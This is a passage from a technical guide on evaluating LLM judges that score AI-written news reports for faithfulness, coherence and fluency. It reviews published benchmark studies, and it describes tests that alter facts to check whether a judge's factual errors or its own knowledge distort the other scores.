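Most benchmarks define faithfulness strictly, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that human raters often apply the definition less strictly. Five models labelled every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. On two benchmarks, the average of the sentence labels matched the human verdicts better than the strict rule did for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five. The raters had also missed errors. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. A judge that applies the strict rule correctly can therefore agree with human labels less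 than a more lenient judge does.

The strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims at random, it will reject at least one claim in about 40% of faithful reports with ten claims.

Neither method accounts for how serious an error is, so it is better to give the judge the labelled claims and have it choose a score from the rubric than to convert 0.5 into a 3 by formula. The Tolbury report would probably get a 3, since the main event and the cost match the article, or a 2 if the evaluator thinks the unqualified promise of safety misleads readers.

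### True additions

The bridge does date from 1931, but the article does not give the date, so the judge should label the claim "not mentioned" and leave its truth to the separate assessment of factual accuracy. A judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) explicitly lists "facts that are only true based on external knowledge" among hallucinations.

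An evaluator may still want to treat a correct date differently from an invented one. FaithBench, a collection of summaries by ten language models, has a separate "Benign" label for details that are not in the article but are supported by world knowledge. Judges apply this label poorly. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave a judge nine human-annotated summaries of an article and asked it to classify a tenth. Of 84 summaries that people had labelled benign, the judge classified only 10 as benign, 51 as consistent with the article and 23 as unfaithful.

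Someone with outside evidence can later check whether the "not mentioned" claims are true. The evaluator can then report that the source supported three of six claims and that one of the other three proved true. The faithfulness score stays at 0.5. An evaluator who wants to allow true additions should report 4 out of 6 beside that score, under a different name.

### How well judges detect unfaithful news summaries

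Current models still add unsupported material when they summarise. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026 on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara.

The main public test of judges is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of supported claims a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Two of the datasets consist of news summaries. AggreFact-CNN has summaries of several sentences, and AggreFact-XSum has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. These were some of the best results in mid-November 2026.

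| System | CNN | XSum | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 76.5 | 75.0 | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 67.6 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Clef | 67.3 | 75.7 | 79.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 67.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |

The last three are decision models, which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. On the longer news summaries, they score only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect. GauntletScore, the commercial system that Hobbs and Hinson developed, breaks claims into parts and submits the parts to two decision models and usually a general-purpose model. It counts evidence against a claim only when two of the models agree.

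The full system has a large lead on CNN, but it may add little to a strong general model. On a sample of about a tenth of the test, its general-purpose model scored 79.6 when asked once about each claim, while the full system scored 80.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Used alone, each of the two decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught about 67% of unsupported ones. A newsroom that relied on either would miss about a third of unsupported claims if its reports resembled the test data.

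Splitting summaries into claims does not reliably improve detection either. Tamber and colleagues tested GPT-4o on four datasets of summaries. Its balanced accuracy averaged 73.0% when it checked lists of claims, compared with 76.6% and 77.4% for two prompts that showed it the whole summary. The prompts differed in other ways, so splitting may not explain the lower accuracy.

Human-annotated examples helped much more. On FaithBench, whose articles are difficult because earlier detectors disagreed about them, the reasoning model o3-mini reached at most 68.8% without examples. With nine annotated summaries of the same article, it reached 84.0%. This method is practical for a fixed set of test articles, but not for today's news, because people would first have to annotate several summaries of every story.

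Some apparent mistakes by judges are mistakes in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check SummEval's summaries for unsupported content. The study counted a summary as faithful only if all three experts had given it 5 for consistency. GPT-5 Mini agreed with these labels 88.7% of the time and Gemini 86.9%, although a judge that called every summary faithful would have agreed 81.6% of the time.

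Two of the researchers then re-examined 100 of the 242 summaries on which the models and the human label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the researchers sided with the models in 87% of cases. They estimate that both models would be about 91% accurate with corrected labels. This estimate may be too high, because they could read the models' explanations while deciding and did not re-examine any summary on which the models and the label agreed.

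Judges can also mark passages as unsupported when the source supports them. *LEMON* (2026) audited the passages that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had marked as unsupported in 90 texts. False alarms were more common than missed errors, but they were concentrated in answers to questions and texts written from data. In the 30 news summaries, nearly all the marked passages were real errors.

### When the source contradicts what the judge learned

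None of these tests isolates cases in which the source is wrong and the judge has learned the truth. The judge can then reject a claim that the source supports because it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created this conflict in question answering.

In one experiment, researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. Thirteen judges then decided whether candidate answers matched the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was Bing Russell, so the judges should have accepted Bing Russell and rejected Shere Khan. Some false references, like this one, were random answers of the same type as the correct answer, and others were plausible.

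The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the true references and then with the false ones.

| Judge | Science questions, random | Science questions, plausible | FreshQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 97.1 → 64.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 → 56.7 | 98.7 → 82.3 | 98.2 → 73.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 96.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 98.1 → 69.7 |
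| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 93.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 97.6 → 95.1 |

Half of the candidates matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%. When the science questions had random false references, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the matching candidates. With either kind of false reference, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

Lee and colleagues have good evidence that parametric knowledge caused the falls in accuracy. When they used a judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, its accuracy hardly changed. The falls were larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for questions about fast-changing facts from the FreshQA dataset. For news, this suggests that a judge may accept an unexpected vote count from last week but resist a wrong date for a famous battle in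 the background paragraph.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. On the science questions with random false references, telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the fall from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Worked examples made almost no difference, and asking it to reason first increased the fall to 66.2 points. In the Mowgli case, it reasoned that Shere Khan was the correct answer and so rejected a candidate that matched the reference. With plausible false references, however, reasoning reduced the fall from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

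These figures do not apply directly to news reports. The judges compared short answers and labelled them "correct" or "incorrect", words that may encourage a judge to consider the truth. A judge scoring faithfulness is given a whole article and assesses support. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to question answering.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, found a milder version of the problem in longer answers. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the human graders. In one example, a deliberately absurd passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the expected answer was yes. GPT-4o acknowledged that the response agreed but marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

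They also found that GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate at answering questions from a passage when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way. They take this as a warning about newer judges, but they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. GPT-5's results in the swapped-answer experiment also give some reason to doubt that the problem is necessarily worse in newer models.

### True, counterfactual and fictional sources

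Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, studied a task closer to writing news from data. The sources were short lists of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They started with 1,023 factual lists based on Czech and Slovak local knowledge. For 912 of these, they made a counterfactual version by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and a fictional version with invented ones. Nine models turned the lists into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

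LLM judges scored faithfulness and fluency from 1 to 5, with a separate prompt for each. The faithfulness judge received the facts and an instruction to "treat every triple as true, even if it is nonsense". The fluency judge received the sentence and a list of names and terms from the source, but not the facts. Its prompt included a grammatical Czech sentence that called Prague the highest mountain in Slovakia and had to score 5.

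The researchers scored 540 texts themselves and used them to refine the faithfulness prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. They then scored another 108 texts that they had not used to refine the prompt. The table shows how well each judge's faithfulness scores agreed with theirs, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| Judge | 540 texts | 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
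| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Claude agreed best with people but was too expensive to run on more than 100,000 texts, so the study used Kimi as the main judge and also ran DeepSeek. For fluency, Kimi's kappa was 0.553 and DeepSeek's was 0.456, and both scored more harshly than people did.

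The two judges scored the same texts, but their average scores changed very differently from factual to counterfactual sources, as shown below.

| Judge | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −0.049 | −0.071 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | −0.177 | −0.198 |

If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the researchers would have concluded that models write noticeably less faithful text when they have to state something false. But fictional sources lowered the faithfulness scores Kimi gave by only 0.030, about 1% of the scale.

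Some of the difference does come from the writing models. When its source list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout instead wrote the true year, 1620. A faithfulness judge should mark this as an error, however strongly its own knowledge supports 1620.

### Why overall agreement hid the bias

Before the new texts, DeepSeek's results did not look alarming, with a kappa of 0.555 and 81% of its scores within one point of the human score. But both figures combine all kinds of source, so they cannot show whether the errors fall mainly on one kind.

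Suppose a judge gives the same scores as people, except that it takes one point off 18 of every 100 texts with a counterfactual source. Its penalty is 0.18, about the size of DeepSeek's. If a third of all texts have counterfactual sources, only 6 in every 100 scores differ from the human ones, each by one point. Weighted kappa hardly falls if the texts vary widely in quality.

The low kappa on the 108 new texts showed that DeepSeek was a weak judge in general, but not which texts it scored unfairly. To find that out, evaluators have to compare the judge's scores with people's separately for each kind of source. Kimi also fails this stricter check. On the texts that people had scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual sources but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This difference of 0.19 is almost four times the penalty measured with Kimi, so even that small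 effect may come from the judge. However, evaluators cannot simply subtract 0.19 from the result for the full dataset, because the texts people scored included a high proportion of difficult cases.

Disbelief may not explain the bias. When the researchers asked the judges to classify sentences, DeepSeek classified 45% of the counterfactual ones as factual, and Kimi classified 44% of the factual ones as counterfactual. DeepSeek scored sentences 0.25 points lower than people did when it classified them as counterfactual, but still 0.20 points lower when it classified them as factual. Kimi scored the sentences it classified as counterfactual higher than people did. Swapping facts may produce odd sentences that judges mark down for reasons other than disbelief.

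Telling the judge which kind of source it had did not help. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.148 on average, mostly for counterfactual sources, but its kappa on the 540 texts fell from 0.592 to 0.499. Kimi's scores changed little more than they did in a rerun of the original prompt.

### Choosing a judge for false sources

The two experiments suggest very different levels of danger, but they do not contradict each other. Lee and colleagues kept only false answers that conflicted with what the judges had learned, and many of the random ones were absurd. Kochelka and colleagues used obscure local facts, on which the judges probably had weak beliefs or none, and a detailed prompt that forbade penalties for implausible content. Most news falls somewhere between these cases. A report on a council meeting resembles the local facts, while a deliberately false story about a famous politician is closer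 to the swapped answers.

Results in both studies depended heavily on the choice of model. GPT-5 handled false references far better than GPT-4o, and Kimi showed a much smaller penalty than DeepSeek with the same instructions. An instruction to use only the source is worth including because it helped GPT-4o somewhat, but it is not enough to make an unsuitable model a reliable judge.

An evaluator can test a judge by adapting the swapped-answer experiment to news. The evaluator starts with an article on the 2024 Olympics in Paris and a faithful report based on it, then changes the host city to Madrid in the article, the report or both.

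| City in the article | City in the report | Expected faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 5 |
| Madrid | Madrid | 5 |
| Paris | Madrid | Clearly lower |
| Madrid | Paris | Clearly lower |

A judge that relies on its own knowledge will lower the score in the second row or fail to lower it in the last. The test set should contain several dozen such reports, covering both famous facts, where the judge's knowledge is strongest, and the local and recent facts that make up most of the real workload. The changes also have to be consistent, because a leftover mention of the Eiffel Tower could be a legitimate reason for uncertainty.

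For deliberately invented news, people should also score a sample of reports from true sources and a sample from false ones. The evaluator can then subtract the average human score from the judge's average score in each group. If the results differ, the judge favours one kind of source, even if its overall kappa is high.

This matters most when the evaluation compares true and invented news. Before concluding that a model writes false stories less faithfully, the evaluator should score the same texts with a second judge from another developer. If the gap is three or four times larger under one judge than under the other, its size reflects the judges more than the model that wrote the stories, and only the human scores can show how much of it is real.

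## Testing whether factual errors lower the other scores

A rubric can instruct the judge to ignore false statements when scoring coherence and fluency, but the scores do not show whether the judge did so. A report on the Tolbury bridge might get 3 for coherence because of a confusing jump between two sentences, or because the judge classed a repair cost as wrong. The second case is an example of criterion confusion, in which a property that belongs to one criterion changes the score on another.

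An exclusion clause, the sentence that tells the judge what not to consider, therefore needs its own test. A judge may well not follow it. The small judge that Bagaria and colleagues studied kept its verdict in more than two thirds of cases when they reversed the meaning of the criterion. Comparing scores on different criteria is not enough, since coherence and faithfulness scores may rise and fall together just because better models write more coherent and more faithful reports. The direct method is to change one property of a text, leave the rest alone and score both versions.

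### Facts that conflict with the source

Hu and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2024 with 1,000 texts, including news summaries, dialogue summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. They altered each text in 18 ways and had judges score every version on 11 criteria. Each alteration was supposed to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones intact. In one dialogue summary, Josh wants a tablet and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian calls Apple the best and warns him off Samsung, and Josh plans to call Brian at once instead of after work. This version is as orderly and grammatical as the original summary, but it contradicts the dialogue.

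The table shows how many points GPT-3.5's average scores fell after five of the alterations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Alteration | Coherence | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.91 | 2.80 | 3.49 |
| A different person, thing or place | 1.91 | 1.97 | 2.57 |
| Added details that the source does not mention | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
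| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.27 | 0.69 |

The original texts had scored close to 5 for coherence, so the conflicting facts lowered the score to about 2. This alteration could change several statements at once, as it did in Josh's case, so a single wrong fact might lower the score less. Putting the sentences in the wrong order, which is a real fault of coherence, lowered it by only 0.15 points. Forty people, given detailed definitions, also compared original and altered versions of four of the texts. They judged that the wrong order damaged coherence and that the conflicting facts did not.

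These statements conflicted with the source rather than with known facts about the world. The judge had the source in its prompt for every criterion, and no model could have learned in training what Brian thinks of Apple. The results show that faithfulness affected the other scores, but they don't show that a judge without the source would mark a report down for a false statement.

GPT-4, which scored a fifth of the texts, was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. It reacted especially strongly to grammatical mistakes and contradictions. This may be because a judge that finds more errors has more to count under the wrong criterion.

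Hu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem. Telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion produced slight and unstable improvements. They also had it list the relevant problems before scoring, check its rating afterwards, or read the definitions of the other criteria, but none of these methods worked reliably. Scores fell similarly even when they left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judges applied a default standard of quality regardless of the criterion in the prompt.

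Both judges were versions from November 2023, so the size of these falls is out of date, but the risk remains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, calls this interference "criteria entanglement" and warns that it can arise in more ways as a rubric grows. Three criteria make three pairs that a judge could confuse, while the 11 criteria in this experiment make 55.

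### The halo effect

An error can also affect the other scores through a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a text makes the separate scores more similar. One glaring mistake might then lower every score, even if the rater understands each criterion.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for halo in 12 LLM judges that scored 977 Portuguese practice essays on five criteria. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's harshness and the criterion's difficulty. If a judge's residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) correlate across criteria, something other than the essay's quality is linking the scores.

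These correlations averaged 0.26 for the LLM judges and 0.15 for trained human raters. The gap just exceeded the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance for a larger halo. But the human raters had scored different essays, in English, on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score two sets of those English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, the human raters had the higher correlations.

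| Comparison | LLM judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | 0.26 (average) | 0.15 (average) |
| Same English essays, set 7 | 0.19 (median) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, set 8 | 0.37 (median) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Even the human raters' halo depended on the analysis. For the same raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the model also included the LLM judges. Sunkavalli regards the comparison with people as unresolved. The judges do show some halo, but there is no good evidence that they show more than trained people do. In a test of six cheaper models, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo.

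A correlation between residuals also does not identify what created the general impression, which could be a false claim, a clumsy opening or the length of the text. Only an alteration test can single out the false claim.

### Scores that hardly move at all

If a test only checks that adding false facts doesn't change the coherence score, a judge that gives every report a 5 for coherence would pass it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that evaluators must measure together how often a judge ignores edits that should not affect the score and how often it reacts to edits that should.

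The researchers had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the format, style or clause order. Others made the claim broader or stronger, for example by turning an improvement in one river basin into an improvement in all basins. Three people decided which edits should change the verdict. The researchers then set each judge's threshold so that the judge ignored at least 90% of the irrelevant edits.

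| Judge | Irrelevant edits ignored | Relevant edits noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average of seven judges | 94.5% | 31.9% |

Llama 4 Scout tied for first on steadiness but missed nine out of ten edits that mattered, so measuring steadiness alone would have hidden this weakness. The percentages may not hold for other judges or for news, since most of the judges were small or inexpensive models and none of the texts were news reports, but it is still worth measuring both steadiness and sensitivity to edits that matter.

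The study also shows how easily a supposedly harmless edit can change what a sentence claims. A model asked to pad sentences without changing their meaning added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In a first batch of 46 padded or expanded sentences, most of the human readers thought about two thirds had changed how much was claimed. A filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but the readers still disagreed too often about longer versions, so Chen and colleagues dropped those versions from the analysis.

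News summaries can reveal the same insensitivity. Donati, Savino and Torroni (2025), in *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, had GPT-4o write 50 summaries of ten Italian news articles, each with a chosen level of quality on one criterion. For low coherence, for instance, GPT-4o shuffled parts of the summary but kept the facts. People checked and corrected the summaries, and one expert then scored them all on five criteria.

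Most judges gave higher scores than the expert, especially for fluency and coherence, where they often gave 4 or 5 to summaries the expert rated as middling. The abstract reports correlations with the expert of 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance, but across all 250 scores the best judge, o4-mini, reached only 0.28, and GPT-4o reached 0.06. These figures are rough because they come from ten articles and a single expert. Donati and colleagues did not report how much a fault in one criterion changed the scores on the others, although summaries built this way would be well suited to measuring it.

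### Facts that make a sentence less predictable

A false fact could lower a fluency score even if the judge never considers whether it is true. To a language model, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1979" is less probable than the same sentence with 1989. The usual measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ)),

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. The two sentences about the Berlin Wall have the same grammar, but the false one has a higher perplexity.

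*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested whether perplexity could replace a prompted score. For fluency on SummEval, perplexity had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings. Prompted scores reached only 0.31, whether the prompt asked for general quality, named the criterion or gave the full rubric. Across all eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation was 0.469 with the full rubric and 0.468 with a prompt that only named the criterion.

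Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that judges partly reward text that resembles their training data instead of following the instructions. Their results make this plausible but do not prove it. They did not show that a judge's scores follow perplexity, because they compared each only with human ratings. Kochelka and colleagues found lower fluency scores for counterfactual sources, which fits this explanation but would fit equally well if the judges lowered scores for claims they treated as false. The distinction matters little to an evaluator at first, because either way a false fact has lowered a score it should not affect.

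### Building a test for a news judge

An evaluator can extend the Paris and Madrid test of faithfulness to coherence and fluency. Suppose a model has written a faithful report from an article about a ceremony marking 35 years since the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. If the evaluator changes 1989 to 1979 in both texts, only their factual accuracy changes. If the evaluator changes the date only in the report, the report also contradicts the article.

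The test set should also include reports with faults that should lower the coherence or fluency score. Otherwise, a judge that never changes its scores would pass.

| Change | Coherence | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact in both source and report | Same | Same | Same |
| False fact in the report only | Same | Same | Lower |
| Sentences of the report shuffled | Lower | Same | Same |
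| Grammar of the report damaged | Same | Lower | Same |

The false fact has to be consistent with the rest of the text. If the report says the wall fell in 1979, the ceremony must mark 45 years, and a woman who was 20 at the time must now be 65. A report that still gives her age as 55 contradicts itself and should score lower on coherence. Two people who do not know which version is the original should read each pair and confirm that both are equally coherent and fluent. Shuffled reports need checking too, because a new order can change who "he" refers to or which event came first, which may affect faithfulness.

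Most of the facts should be ones likely to appear in the judge's training data, because otherwise it has no basis for detecting the error. A smaller group of reports about obscure or invented places should be included for comparison. The cost of the repairs in Tolbury is not in any judge's training data, so changing it from £4 million to £6 million in both texts should have almost no effect on the scores. If coherence falls by 0.2 points for both the Berlin Wall and Tolbury, the drop is probably due to the editing rather than the factual error.

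The judge should score each version in a separate call, without any sign that another version exists. The evaluator should average several ratings, or use the probability-weighted score, so that random variation does not hide a small effect.

If the judge's prompts for coherence and fluency contain only the report, the first two rows of the table give it the same text, so one comparison is enough for both. If the prompts also include the source, as G-Eval's coherence prompt does, the evaluator needs to run both comparisons. The altered report is the same in each, so any difference between the two results comes from the source.

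### The calculation

These invented coherence scores are for ten reports, before and after the evaluator made one fact false in both the source and the report.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True version | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| False version | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
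| Difference | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The average difference is −0.10, and the standard deviation of the differences, s, is 0.17. A 95% confidence interval for the average is

−0.10 ± t × s/√n,

where n is the number of reports and t, for ten reports, is 2.26. This gives −0.10 ± 0.12, or −0.22 to 0.02. Working with differences matters because some reports are simply better than others. Treating the two rows as unrelated groups would make the interval almost twice as wide.

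The interval includes 0, so an ordinary significance test would find no effect, but that isn't enough for the judge to pass because the data are also compatible with a fall of 0.22 points. The evaluator should decide before the test how large a shift is acceptable. Someone who needs to detect differences of 0.3 points between news-writing systems might allow 0.2. The judge passes if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. If the interval crosses one of the limits, as it does here, the evaluator needs more reports.

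When only the report changes, the evaluator wants the faithfulness score to fall clearly and might require the whole interval for the change to be below −1. Suppose a larger test with 40 reports, in which the judge sees the source for every criterion, gives these results.

| Score | False fact in source and report | False fact in report only |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) | −0.90 (−1.16 to −0.64) |
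| Fluency | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.00) | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.01) |
| Faithfulness | −0.12 (−0.26 to 0.02) | −1.60 (−1.89 to −1.31) |

Fluency passes both times. Coherence passes when the fact is false in both texts. Its interval now excludes 0, so the effect is real, but it is smaller than the evaluator's limit. Coherence fails badly when the fact is false only in the report. The false date is the same in both cases, so the extra fall of 0.80 points comes from the conflict with the source. This judge is therefore lowering coherence scores for unfaithful statements.

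The faithfulness score falls, as it should, when only the report changes. The result is inconclusive when a fact is false in both texts. If the average and spread stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 120 reports to bring the whole interval inside the limit.

A small average fall can also hide a few large ones. A mean fall of 0.10 points could come from four reports out of 40 that each lost a full point, which would be serious if a single score decides whether the newsroom publishes a report. The evaluator should also look at the largest falls. If one report has several altered versions, the evaluator should average their score differences before the calculation, because they are not independent.

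Sunkavalli's audit gives a rough idea of how many texts to use. A paired test on 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five score shifts between model versions, which ranged from 45 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The fifth shift was 19 points and needed about 100 essays. Since all five version changes shifted the scores, an evaluator should also repeat the test whenever the judge's model changes.

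### When the judge fails

The evaluator should first reread the reports whose scores fell most, in case an edit introduced a contradiction or an awkward phrase. If the edits are sound, the remedy depends on which comparison failed.

If the coherence or fluency score falls only when the report conflicts with the source, as in the example, the evaluator should score that criterion in a separate call without the source. This is more dependable than adding another instruction, because instructions helped little in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

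If coherence or fluency scores fall even when the source and report agree, removing the source will not be enough. The evaluator can make the exclusion clause more specific, for example by naming dates and figures, and try another judge if the scores still fall. Each attempt needs new reports, because a prompt adjusted until it works on 40 reports may fail on the next 40.

If every available judge fails, the evaluator could replace well-known names and dates with invented or neutral ones before scoring coherence and fluency, keeping each replacement consistent throughout a report. This removes most of the details the judge could identify as false and preserves the order and grammar of the text. The evaluator would also need to compare scores for true reports with and without the replacements, because unfamiliar names may affect the scores too.

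If the faithfulness score falls when the source and report contain the same false fact, the judge may have the problem that Lee and colleagues found in question answering, and the evaluator should try another model. The same applies if the score does not fall when only the report contains the false fact.

If factual errors still lower the other scores, the evaluator should publish the size of the shift beside the scores and avoid using them to compare true news with invented news. Correcting every false report by the average shift would not fix the scores, because some reports lose a full point and others lose nothing. The scores may still be useful for comparing two systems that wrote from the same sources, as long as both make about the same number of factual errors. If one system makes more, its coherence score may be lower only because of those errors, which are already counted in the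 factual accuracy score.

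## Checking the scores against human ratings

A judge can pass the tests in the previous section and still give higher scores to reports that careful readers think are worse. An evaluator has to compare the judge's scores with human ratings to detect this. The comparison is only as reliable as those ratings, and people often disagree about the same text.

### How far people agree with one another

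In SummEval, the five crowd workers' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.49. The three experts agreed less at first, with an alpha of 0.41, and reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they could see each other's scores.

The crowd's higher initial agreement does not make its scores a better standard, because raters can agree fairly well with one another without applying the criteria. Haldar and colleagues compared the crowd's median score for each summary with the experts' median. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence and 0.06 for relevance, and below −0.3 for both faithfulness and fluency. They also treated the crowd's scores on two criteria as if they came from two raters. Alpha was between 0.36 and 0.57 for every pair of criteria, which suggests that the workers based all four scores on one general impression. The experts' alpha across pairs averaged only 0.05.

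Low agreement scores can also be misleading. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters scored each of 5,364 texts, including news summaries, written by nine models. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28. When almost every text deserves a top score, raters would often agree by chance, so even a few disagreements lower alpha sharply.

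Agreement also depends on how researchers choose the raters. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human and machine summaries of five kinds of material, including news. They tested 787 crowd workers on 20 examples that experts had scored, and kept the 167 whose scores correlated with the experts' at 0.65 or more on every criterion. They later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted too far from the other workers'. The remaining workers' alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. Screening raters this way gives a steady standard to compare a judge with, but it does not show how well ordinary newspaper readers would agree.

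A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret unless it is compared with how well people agree with each other on the same texts, measured with the same statistic.

### Coherence, faithfulness and fluency on SummEval

Haldar and colleagues made this comparison for two open-weight judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. They compared each judge with the median of the three experts, and each expert with the median of the other two. These are the alphas for all 1,600 summaries.

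| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

For coherence, the judges agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with one another. The judges were further behind on faithfulness and slightly ahead on relevance, where the experts agreed least. The comparison favours the judges a little, because a median of three ratings varies less than a median of two.

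Fluency is the exception. The experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma gave the same score as the experts for only 13% of all summaries and Qwen for 25%. When the judges disagreed with the experts, they usually scored lower. They still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen, so the negative alphas come largely from the judges' lower scores.

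Haldar and colleagues suggest that their rubric contributed to this. It repeats SummEval's written definition of fluency, which the experts did not apply literally to the lower-case summaries. The researchers did not test this explanation, but an evaluator could by restoring the capitals and scoring the summaries again.

Another study, *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), tested 16 small judges with up to 14 billion parameters. Harshness cannot explain its low fluency results, because harshness does not affect rank correlation. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval for five of the eight best judges.

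| Judge | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Fluency had the lowest correlation for seven of the eight judges. Laddha and colleagues conclude that small judges assess logical structure better than surface quality. The correlations could also be low because most of the human fluency scores are at or near 5. This leaves few differences in rank for a judge to reproduce, and many of those come from small disagreements among the experts.

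Phi-4's coherence result is not comparable with the 0.58 that GPT-4 achieved with G-Eval in 2023, although it is higher. Laddha and colleagues correlated the scores for all the summaries at once, while the G-Eval figure is an average of correlations within each article.

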